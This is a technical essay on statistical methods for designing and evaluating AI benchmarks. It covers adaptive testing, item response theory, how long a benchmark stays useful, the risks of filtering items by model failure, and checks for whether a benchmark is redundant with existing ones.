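Adaptive testing needs software that waits for each answer before choosing the next item. A fixed subset of informative items doesn't need such software and often performs about as well. In the main experiment by Balkır and colleagues, a fixed subset had an average τ of 0.71 and beat adaptive selection on four of the nine combinations. The fixed subset was less dependable in another experiment, where the three models under test came from developers absent from the calibration data. Its average τ across the nine combinations was 0.63, against 0.76 for adaptive selection, and it ranked the models in roughly reverse order on both versions of TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods.

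The results for safety tests are also mixed. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking, which selects items adaptively, to six safety benchmarks. They measured how many items were needed to produce a ranking that had a 0.90 correlation with the full one. On AIR-Bench 2024, six of the 5,694 items were enough. On HarmBench, random selection did as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

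Adaptive selection should help most when a few items discriminate much better than the rest, so Spagliardi and colleagues suggest first checking how widely discrimination varies among items. This check is imperfect, since SafetyBench has one of the widest spreads of the six benchmarks. A correlation of 0.90 across a broad mix of models doesn't show that six items could separate the leading models, which may differ from one another far less than the models in the sample do.

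Estimates of latent ability can make such leaders look further apart than the evidence justifies. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of that spread probably comes from the scale, which stretches small differences near the ceiling. With a = 1 and items of equal difficulty, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 logits apart. The standard errors are also large near the ceiling. Spagliardi and colleagues, however, treat the spread as extra resolution.

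*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers test new versions on 519 questions, which takes about three hours per run. She and Lin used the first 287 of 574 past runs for calibration, then tried to reproduce the full scores of the other 287 from fewer questions.

| Method | Average error with 100 questions (points) | With 200 questions (points) |
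|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed subset spread evenly over difficulty | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities (D-optimality) | 1.97 | 1.03 |

Adaptive testing that modeled several abilities was the most accurate method, but the team deployed the fixed subsets. Fixed subsets can run in parallel, have a workload known in advance, and let developers compare versions question by question. They also transferred to five other families of agents without recalibration, with an average error of 1.47 points when using 200 questions. More sophisticated fixed subsets, chosen by clustering similar questions, did worse than random samples of the same size.

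The accuracy the team gave up is small compared with the uncertainty in the benchmark itself. Even the full 519-question score has a standard error of up to 2.2 points as a measure of performance on similar questions, and no method that aims to reproduce that score can remove this error.

### The signal-to-noise ratio of a whole benchmark

Evaluators often have only overall scores for a candidate benchmark. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define a ratio for this case:

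signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's score over its last training checkpoints / mean of those scores

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

When the two means are equal, they cancel, and the ratio is the range of scores divided by the noise. A benchmark with scores from 40% to 60% and 5 points of noise then has a ratio of 20/5 = 4. One with scores from 62% to 70% and 1 point of noise has a ratio of 8. The second benchmark separates models better, even though its scores are closer together.

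Heineman and colleagues tested the ratio on a common decision for developers, choosing training data by comparing small models. They used models trained on 25 different collections of text and checked how often the order of two small models matched the order of the corresponding larger ones. Across benchmarks, this success rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio and only a weak one with signal or noise alone. Adding items did not always help, since 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, had a higher ratio than the whole test and predicted the order of the larger models more often. Ten of the 20 subjects with many faulty items were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

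Finer scoring can raise the ratio without new items. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, replacing pass or fail with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and the share of correct decisions from 68% to 95%. Outside evaluators of frontier systems can rarely do this, because developers seldom reveal those probabilities.

The evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the noise is variation during training, which is the right kind for comparing training methods. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining the same model with a different random seed moved its score about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-item test. A customer choosing between finished models doesn't retrain them, so the noise that matters comes from the choice of test items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models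 that interpret images and video, makes this distinction. Over three runs of one model, the standard deviation of the score was below half a point on each task measured, but repeated runs use the same items and so miss the main source of uncertainty. For finished frontier systems, evaluators should therefore divide the spread of the leaders' scores by the standard error from item sampling.

### Tests that no model has taken

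All these methods depend on results from earlier models, and they work best when the new model resembles those models. Li, Tang and colleagues estimated item parameters for ARC, a science test, from models released before May 2024. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126 on later models, compared with 0.084 on a random selection of models. Frontier systems are a harder case. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a model stronger than all the earlier ones soon reaches items that they all failed, and the method can't rank those items by difficulty. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) does not require all earlier models to have answered the same questions, but it still needs their answers.

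If a test has not been written yet, the evaluator can average its information over the difficulties it might have. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) does this for existing items whose difficulty is uncertain. Suppose a proposed test has an even chance of matching the leaders' ability or of being 3 logits too hard. With a = 1, each item carries either 0.25 or 0.045 units of information, or 0.15 on average. An item from an existing test known to be 1.5 logits too easy carries the same amount, without the expense of writing new items.

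A pilot can settle which case is true before the evaluator pays for the full test. If 30 trial items have similar difficulty and a = 1, the evaluator can use one model's answers to estimate the items' difficulty relative to that model's ability, with a standard error of about 0.37 logits. That is enough to distinguish a well-matched test from one that is 3 logits too hard. But the average pass rate can mislead, because a test with half trivial items and half impossible ones has a 50% pass rate and reveals nothing. To guard against this, the evaluator can run two or more leading models on the pilot and count the items on which they disagree.

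The alternative is to forecast difficulty from the items themselves. Educational testing has long needed such forecasts because trying out new questions on students is slow and expensive, as *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) notes. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) has language models both rate the difficulty of medical exam questions and answer them. These forecasts predict difficulty for people, which may be a poor guide to difficulty for models. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) instead predicts how AI models will perform on new questions, including those from other kinds of task.

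Even a rough forecast of an item's difficulty can be useful, because there may be only five or six leading models to try the item on. If the item's discrimination (a) is 1, a forecast with a standard error of one logit gives as much information about its difficulty as the answers of four models whose ability matches that difficulty.

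## Setting the difficulty of a new test

An evaluator who can forecast a new test's difficulty, even roughly, still has to decide how hard to make it. Items that the current leading models pass about half the time give the most information about them. But models keep improving, so a test that fits this year's leaders may be too easy for next year's. A harder test leaves more room for scores to rise but gives less information at first.

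### How long a test stays useful

If all the items on a test have the same difficulty and a discrimination of a = 1, each item gives at least half its peak information when its pass rate is between about 15% and 85%, a range of 3.5 logits of ability.

Suppose the leading models gain 2 logits a year. If they pass 50% of the items at launch, they need 1.76 logits to reach about 85%, which takes about 0.9 years. Starting from 10%, they need about 4 logits, which takes about two years. However, the harder test gives less than half its peak information for the first two or three months.

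The table gives the average information per item for these two tests and for one whose items vary in difficulty.

| Test | At launch | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items at a 50% pass rate at launch | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| All items at a 10% pass rate at launch | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Difficulties spread evenly from 2 logits below the leaders to 6 above | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

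The mixed test never does as well as a well-matched one, but it stays useful the longest. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the same choice between items of similar difficulty, which make a test sensitive within a narrow range, and items of varied difficulty, which cover a wide range but give noisier results. Adding more items helps in either case.

An evaluator who knows how long a test has to last can calculate the best starting pass rate. With a = 1, the average information over a period equals the rise in the pass rate divided by the logits gained, and that rise is largest when it is centred on 50%. A test meant to last one year should therefore start at a pass rate of about 27% and end at about 73%, while a test meant to last two years should start at about 12%. This assumes that information is worth the same throughout the test's life, so an evaluator who has to choose a model next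 month should aim for 50% instead.

### Forecasting useful life with the Epoch Capabilities Index

To make this forecast for a real test, an evaluator needs a common scale for models and benchmarks, and a measured rate of progress on that scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) offers both. It applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

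C is the model's capability, and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α play the same roles as an item's difficulty and discrimination. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of shared tests and models connects them. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together in a statistical fit (*Methodology*), then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

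The slope matters as much as the difficulty. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, the slope reflects how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

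Epoch AI assumes that the noise in a benchmark score shrinks towards 0% and 100% as it does for a single item, so the 15–85% range still applies. The time until the leading model reaches 85% is

useful life = (D + 1.76/α − C) / g

where C is the leader's current capability and g is the frontier's gain per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put that gain at 0.55 of its own units per year, which is roughly 13 to 16 ECI points. At 15 points a year, a test with WeirdML's slope that starts at 50% stays useful for about a year and a half. One with ARC-AGI's slope lasts about seven months.

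An evaluator can pilot a candidate test on models whose ECI is known. Suppose models at 140, 150 and 160 score 4%, 10% and 23%. The curve through these points has a slope of 0.10 and a difficulty of 172, so if the leading model is at 160, the top score would reach 85% in about two years.

That estimate is very uncertain. If the pilot had 100 items, sampling error alone would leave the slope anywhere between about 0.05 and 0.15, and the useful life between about 1.2 and 4.3 years. Low scores contain little information about how steeply the curve will rise, and they can also bias the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that it probably overestimated the difficulty of its newest benchmarks because they had few high scores. An evaluator who overestimates D by 10 points will overestimate the test's useful life by eight months.

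The rate of progress can change too. The same researchers found that it roughly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none, so the change may not be real. But a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because models that reason at length arrived just then.

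Finally, models don't improve equally at everything. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken. For a specialised benchmark, extrapolating from its own scores may work better than using the general index. The estimates also depend on which results are fitted. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* obtained different values by using more benchmarks, treating each level of reasoning effort as a separate model and including human results.

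I would use the forecast to choose between candidate tests with very different expected lifespans, such as six months and two years, and to decide when to check again. The forecast is too imprecise to set a retirement date.

### When a test has too few hard items

Estimates of ability also go wrong when a test has too few items that the model fails. In a recent test, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer immediately, without working through each problem in writing. The evaluators wanted to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The evaluation group METR introduced this measure for software tasks.

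Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 31 short-answer benchmarks in the test, which left little data to fix the upper end of the curve relating success to task length. The curve gave a time horizon of 150 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval that began at 13 minutes and had no upper limit. The evaluators then added ten invented benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to one hour.

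Most of the extra precision came from the assumption. The median estimate was 1.6 hours with a single invented benchmark of 32-hour tasks, and 13 minutes with twenty invented benchmarks whose task lengths started at one hour. A score of zero is plausible for tasks that take people several days, but much less plausible for tasks that take two to four hours.

Task length was also a poor guide to what Astra could do. It solved nearly all the causal reasoning questions but only 15% of the KenKen number puzzles, where its estimated time horizon was under a minute. A single curve may not describe such an uneven model well, even if the test includes many long tasks.

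To limit how high an ability estimate can go, test designers can write some tasks well above the leading models' current level and run the models on them. These tasks add little to today's ranking, but they will help rank later models.

### Selecting questions that current models fail

A seemingly simple way to guarantee difficulty is to keep only the questions that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built this way. Experts submitted questions, and the organisers rejected those that leading models answered correctly. The remaining questions went through two stages of human review. Reviewers did not have to work through a solution that would take more than about five minutes.

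This filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, since a model that gives the right answer to such a question appears to fail. Let w be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and p the chance that the models answer a sound question correctly. If the models never happen to match a wrong key, then

share of wrong keys after filtering = w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − p))

Filtering out questions that current models answer correctly raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, more so as models improve. Suppose 5% of submissions have wrong keys and all of them survive the filter. Their share rises to 10% if the models can answer half of the sound questions, to 21% if they can answer 80%, and to 51% if they can answer 95%.

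Keeping only the questions that models fail also makes the test look harder than it is, because a model may fail a question by bad luck and pass it the next time. If a model's chances of passing the submitted questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it will score about 33% when it retakes the questions it failed. An evaluator might mistake that for progress. Comparing models on the test is also unfair to those used for filtering, because an equally able model with different weaknesses may score higher.

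FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The reviewers also recorded faults in the worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score, so the 1,143 revisions can't be taken as a count of wrong answer keys.

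Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the entire overall gain came from those questions, they made up roughly a quarter of the test.

The corrected test may slightly favor current models. Zhai and colleagues used several models to check answers and suggest repairs, although human experts made the final decisions. The experts had less of this help on questions that no model could solve, so they may have been more likely to leave those as uncertain. Auditors can still use the link between errors and model confidence. When several strong models confidently give the same answer that differs from the key, an expert should check the key first.

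Even a hard test that specialists write and check can contain many errors, as FrontierMath did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12.

A designer can use model failures to find candidate questions. A second expert should solve each one without seeing the answer key. The test should also keep some questions that models sometimes answer correctly. Final scores should come from new model runs, not the runs used to find the questions.

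### Four ways to find harder tasks

Designers can also look for kinds of tasks that are still difficult for models. The reasoning benchmarks that Epoch AI considers obsolete used text-only tasks that were easy to grade, that human experts could solve, and that took those experts no more than a few hours. Epoch AI recommends dropping at least one of these four features, although this requires more time and money.

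| What changes | Example | Best score | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks use images and space | Matching furniture parts to assembly steps | About 40% (May 2026) | About a week of one person's work |
| Tasks are longer | GraphWalks, which involves tracing links through a very long text | 80% (May 2026) | Tokens and running time |
| Outputs are hard to grade | First Proof, a test of research mathematics | 9 of 10 (October 2026) | Thirty expert reviewers for two days |
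| Problems are beyond human experts | FrontierMath Erdős, a set of open problems | 3% (September 2026) | Up to about $20,000 of compute per model |

The furniture test shows that a visual benchmark can take little work to build. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. People seem to finish the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch AI checked this only lightly.

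Length alone does less to keep a test difficult. Claude Mythos reached 80% on GraphWalks, where earlier models had stayed below 40%. Epoch AI expects more lasting difficulty from long runs of a strategic card game, which would test whether a model learns from experience, and from very large software projects, such as writing a C compiler as good as the standard ones. Such tasks are expensive, so a test will probably contain few of them. With 20 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, which is too large to separate models with similar scores.

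For outputs that are hard to grade, Epoch AI suggests using institutions where people already judge each other's work, such as conferences and writing contests. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. First Proof (2026) built a similar process for research mathematics. Five AI systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the anonymised solutions, which amounts to more than one reviewer-day per solution.

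The test may soon be too easy. ProofCouncil, a system that calls GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round, and every problem in the new round was solved by at least one system. The difference between nine and seven is too small to show whether ProofCouncil is better than Astra alone.

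The reviewers also graded citations and writing, where the systems had more room to improve. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for writing. An expensive expert review can therefore remain informative after correctness stops separating the systems, if the evaluator cares about citations and writing.

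### Open problems as test items

Unsolved problems avoid one weakness of ordinary exams because no model can have learned the answers in training. Epoch AI expanded its collection FrontierMath: Open Problems to 50 problems in July 2026, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that a fixed set provides a denominator for the success rate. A list of AI successes doesn't show how many problems the models tried and failed to solve.

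Writing checkable open problems has proved difficult. Epoch AI removed five problems from *FrontierMath* between March and September 2026, according to the benchmark's changelog. Two had checking programs that could miss correct solutions, and another might have had no counterexample small enough to check. The other two were not important enough. One of these, a conjecture about hypergraphs, was the first problem in the benchmark that AI solved.

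The changelog also records that in August, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square array of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular. The same month, it credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, because the mathematicians could not clearly separate their ideas from the AI's. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and applied it to several problems. An evaluator comparing models needs to treat these joint results separately, since they partly measure the people involved.

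In late November, the latest changelog entry was still from 16 September, before the autumn's largest results. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of other open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems attempted. About 63% of the results were full solutions, so roughly 6% of the problems attempted were fully solved. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

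Famous problems were resolved even faster. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in papers. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis. At the same rate, about a third of the problems in Epoch AI's collection would be resolved within six months. The comparison is rough, because famous problems attract more effort and most don't have to be checkable by a small program. Still, test designers can no longer assume that a collection of open problems will stay useful for years.

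FrontierMath Erdős is a newer and more controlled test. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 significant problems from the 652 still unsolved on his website of Paul Erdős's questions. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two, and that four other models solved none. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

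These scores are too low to rank the models. A model with a true success rate of 4% would have about a 6% chance of solving none of the 68 problems, and Astra's two-problem lead could easily be luck. The scores are much more useful as evidence of how common such breakthroughs were in September. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed the test for that purpose and gave every model the same problems and budget.

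The budget had a large effect on Astra's results. With more attempts and often more money per attempt, it solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. A model could also find a proof and still fail the test because formalising the proof would exceed the budget. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to a different Erdős problem, on unit distances, took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean. Binder estimates that solving an open problem costs $110 on average and formalising a solution costs $940, though these averages come from different sets of problems.

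Open problems are also hard to reuse. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. But if it excludes the five that Astra solved, Astra necessarily scores zero on the other 63, so a new model can't do worse. To compare successive models fairly, an evaluator would need to save each model's results on fresh problems and keep the solutions private until the next model had tried them.

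### Scores without a ceiling

Optimisation tasks can still measure progress after models surpass human experts. A model tries to improve a measurable result rather than pass or fail, so the best human result is just one point on the scale. Epoch AI gives three examples. AlgoTune measures how much models can speed up numerical programs. ALE-Bench tests how well models write programs that search for good solutions under constraints. In PostTrainBench, models try to improve other AI models through further training, and the best result in May 2026 was 51.1%.

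A score without a formal maximum, such as a program's speed, can still stop separating models, because a program can't run faster than the hardware allows. The best possible result is often unknown, so if the leading models' scores bunch together, the models may have reached the limit or may all have missed the same idea. More computing can also improve a result, so a fair comparison needs a fixed limit on computing.

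How an evaluator combines such scores can decide the ranking. Suppose one model makes a single program 100 times faster and leaves nine unchanged, while another doubles the speed of all ten. The first has an average speed-up of 10.9 and the second 2. With the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes, the first scores 1.6 and the second still scores 2. The geometric mean is usually better when the evaluator wants reliable improvement across many programs.

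These benchmarks don't fit directly into the ECI, because Epoch AI requires scores between 0 and 1. An evaluator can convert the results by setting a threshold and scoring each model by the share of tasks on which it exceeds that threshold. If the leading models double the speed of 90% of the programs but make only 40% of them ten times faster, a tenfold threshold will separate the models better than a twofold one. As models improve, the evaluator can raise the threshold without writing new tasks, and rescore earlier models from their saved results.

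## Checking that a candidate measures something new

A test can be hard, well built and precise, and still rank models in the same order as existing tests. To check for this, an evaluator needs scores from the same models on both the candidate and the existing benchmarks. The evaluator can then correlate the candidate with each existing benchmark, try to predict its scores from all of them together, or estimate how many independent dimensions of model performance the suite measures with and without it.

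### Correlation with one benchmark at a time

The quickest check is to find the candidate's highest correlation with any existing benchmark. Evaluators usually compute it on ranks so that a difference in difficulty between the two tests does not affect it. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) suggest accepting a new benchmark if this correlation is below 0.7 and treating it as redundant above 0.9. These are rules of thumb drawn from the 22 benchmarks they studied.

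Sha and Zhao's clearest case of redundancy is on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models run by the company Hugging Face. Across 4,576 models, scores on two of its six benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a knowledge test), correlate at 0.96. The correlation stays between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups they checked.

A benchmark's description is a poor guide to such overlap. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software functions correctly, has 20 categories, but Sha and Zhao found that they form only seven groups. One group contains simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript, which test much the same skill.

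Difficulty is also a poor guide to whether a benchmark measures something new. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 54 benchmarks for AI agents, running each of eight models in two harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools). They then picked benchmarks one at a time. After 12 picks, each of the other 42 had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. The 12 ranged from very hard to easy, while some hard benchmarks, such as the programming test BigCodeBench, were largely predictable from others.

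This does not show that the other 42 are dispensable. A correlation of 0.7 leaves about half the variation unexplained. With 16 independent systems, the 95% confidence interval around it would run from about 0.31 to 0.89, but these 16 are not fully independent because they share only eight models. Each of the 42 also had 12 chances to reach the threshold by luck.

### Predicting the candidate's scores

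A candidate may correlate only moderately with each existing benchmark and still be predictable from several of them together. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, tested for this with 51 models and 12 benchmarks of spatial reasoning and related skills that robots need. For each benchmark, they left out one model at a time, fitted a regression to the others and predicted the missing score. The usual measure of success is

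R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean score)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the predictions typically miss by 5, R² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75.

R² was highest, at 0.73, for Where2Place, in which a model has to point to a suitable spot in an image. Another pointing test in the suite ranks models almost identically. No single benchmark matched ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, that closely. The closest correlated with it at 0.76, which would explain about 57% of the variation, but the other 11 benchmarks together explained 71%. R² was lowest, at 0.32, for RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes.

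*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* applies the same idea to a much sparser table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with only 23% of the cells filled. Its method, BenchPress, predicts each missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's general level and two hidden factors that capture what is left. With half of each model's known scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points. Using scores from just five selected benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, reduced it to 3.9, though the researchers chose those benchmarks using the same data. A stricter test predicted scores for 27 models, using five known scores from each model and data only from models released before it. The median error was 4.8 points. The 3.9 and 4.8 figures are slightly too low because they count the known scores as predictions with no error.

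Errors of this size matter more when models' scores are close. BenchPress ordered 92% of pairs correctly when the true gap was at least five points, and 84% of all pairs that were not tied. These figures suggest that it ordered only about 56% of the untied pairs with smaller gaps correctly, barely better than chance, though this estimate is rough because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks. The method can show that a test adds little to the general picture of a model, but it can't replace a test meant to separate the leading models.

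### Effective dimensionality

Effective dimensionality (ED) describes a whole suite with one number. To compute it, an evaluator subtracts each test's average score and applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the table into independent patterns of difference between models. Each pattern has a singular value σ, and σ² is the amount of variation that belongs to it. Sha and Zhao define

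ED = (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

If one pattern accounts for all the variation, ED is 1. If k patterns have equal shares, ED is k.

Suppose four models take three tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 40 |

After subtracting the averages, every entry is +10 or −10. Tests 1 and 2 match exactly, so they form a single pattern with σ² = 8 × 10² = 800. Test 3 is uncorrelated with them and forms a second pattern with σ² = 400. The suite therefore has ED = 1,200² / (800² + 400²) = 1.8. The next table adds a fourth test to this suite.

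| Candidate's scores for A, B, C and D | Relation to the existing tests | New ED |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 50, 50 | Copy of test 1 | 1.6 |
| 60, 40, 60, 40 | Copy of test 3 | 2.0 |
| 60, 40, 40, 60 | Uncorrelated with all three | 2.7 |

The copy of test 3 raises ED even though it adds nothing new, because it gives the two existing patterns equal weight. So an evaluator who sees ED rise should still check the correlations. Tests with widely spread scores also have more influence on ED, unless the evaluator first rescales every test to the same standard deviation.

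The six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard have an ED of about 1.7. Removing MMLU-Pro changes the ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, changes it by 0.30. Sha and Zhao conclude that the leaderboard has roughly two axes and that the equivalent of 4.3 of its six scores is redundant.

The second conclusion goes too far. For k tests with equal standard deviations, the formula reduces to

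ED = k / (1 + (k − 1) · m)

where m is the average squared correlation between tests. Six tests that all correlated at 0.71 would have an ED of 1.7. Yet any five of them would explain only about 66% of the variation in the sixth, so each test would still contain a good deal that the others lacked.

Noise raises ED because random differences between models look like extra patterns. BigCodeBench has an ED of 29 when every item counts as a separate test. When Sha and Zhao compared it with shuffled data, only about eight patterns were stronger than chance would produce. When they split the models into random halves, only the first pattern clearly recurred, while the second recurred marginally. They therefore treat ED as an upper bound and recommend it for screening.

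### The general factor and "Claudiness"

Benchmarks overlap so much mainly because models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captures about half the variation and gives positive weight to a wide range of benchmarks, so it works as a measure of general capability.

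The second component is only borderline significant. It is high for models that are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". BenchPress's second factor also has Claude models in four of the top five places, but it contrasts coding and long documents with web search and competition mathematics. The two datasets share many models, so their agreement on Claude is only weak confirmation.

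Other studies find more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight across 60 models and 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension and social and ethical judgment. Part of the disagreement comes from how each study chose the number of factors. Maimon and colleagues kept enough to explain 85% of the variation, among other criteria. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* kept the number that best predicted missing scores, and because most of its table was empty, extra factors would tend to fit noise. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that older studies also disagreed, finding either three factors or one, and suggests that AI may need a different range of tests from the one psychologists developed for people.

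Evaluators can work around this disagreement by checking whether a candidate overlaps with an existing test more than general capability explains. They predict each model's scores on both tests from a separate measure of general capability, then correlate the residuals (the gaps between actual and predicted scores) across models. When Navasardyan and Davtyan did this, the average correlation among their 12 benchmarks fell from 0.49 to 0.25. The correlation between the two pointing tests only fell from 0.86 to 0.80, so they test the same specific skill. The correlation between ERQA and another spatial test, EmbSpatial, fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so most of that overlap came from general capability.

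### When a low correlation is only noise

A test that gave every model a random score would pass all three checks. It would correlate with nothing, no other test could predict it, and it would raise ED. An evaluator therefore needs to know a candidate's reliability, the share of the variation in its scores that would recur if the test were repeated. When the main source of noise is the choice of items,

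reliability = 1 − SE² / (variance of the models' scores)

where SE is the standard error of one model's score. Noise in either test pulls their correlation towards zero, and the standard correction reverses this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x · reliability of y)

If two tests correlate at 0.60 and have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation corrected for measurement noise is 0.60 / √0.56 = 0.80. The candidate looked new under the 0.7 rule, but much of the apparent difference was noise.

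The correction can mislead when the reliabilities are uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.60 with two reliabilities of 0.5 gives a corrected value of 1.2, which is impossible for a correlation. The formula also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the same software fault lowers a model's score on both, the tests will look more alike than they are.

Reliability also helps to interpret a low R², because the share of a candidate's variation that is neither noise nor predictable from other tests is roughly its reliability minus R². Navasardyan and Davtyan acknowledge that noise could explain why some of their benchmarks were hard to predict. For RealWorldQA, noise from the choice of questions explains little of the low R². With 765 questions and an average score of 68%, the standard error is 1.7 points, while the models' scores have a standard deviation of 9.0. That gives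 a reliability of 0.96, and subtracting the R² of 0.32 leaves about 0.64. Some of that 0.64 may still come from differences in how developers ran the test, because the dataset combines published scores with new runs.

### Why the choice of models matters

The correlation between two benchmarks can depend heavily on which models are sampled. Across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about +0.50 between MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. In a subset of 188 models that over-represents well-known ones, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. But after they controlled for size, the correlation was still positive in the full set (+0.32) and negative in the subset (−0.63), so something else about which models entered the subset must matter.

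Benchmarks tend to correlate highly when they are compared across a wide range of models. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Its data include models released years apart, and a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

Comparing only frontier systems has the opposite effect. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and 2 points among the leaders. Two 500-item tests both measure it, but each also depends on a separate skill with a standard deviation of 3 points. Sampling noise adds 1.8 points to each score. The correlation between the tests is then

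- across all models, 100 / (100 + 9 + 3.2) = 0.89
- among the leaders, 4 / (4 + 9 + 3.2) = 0.25.

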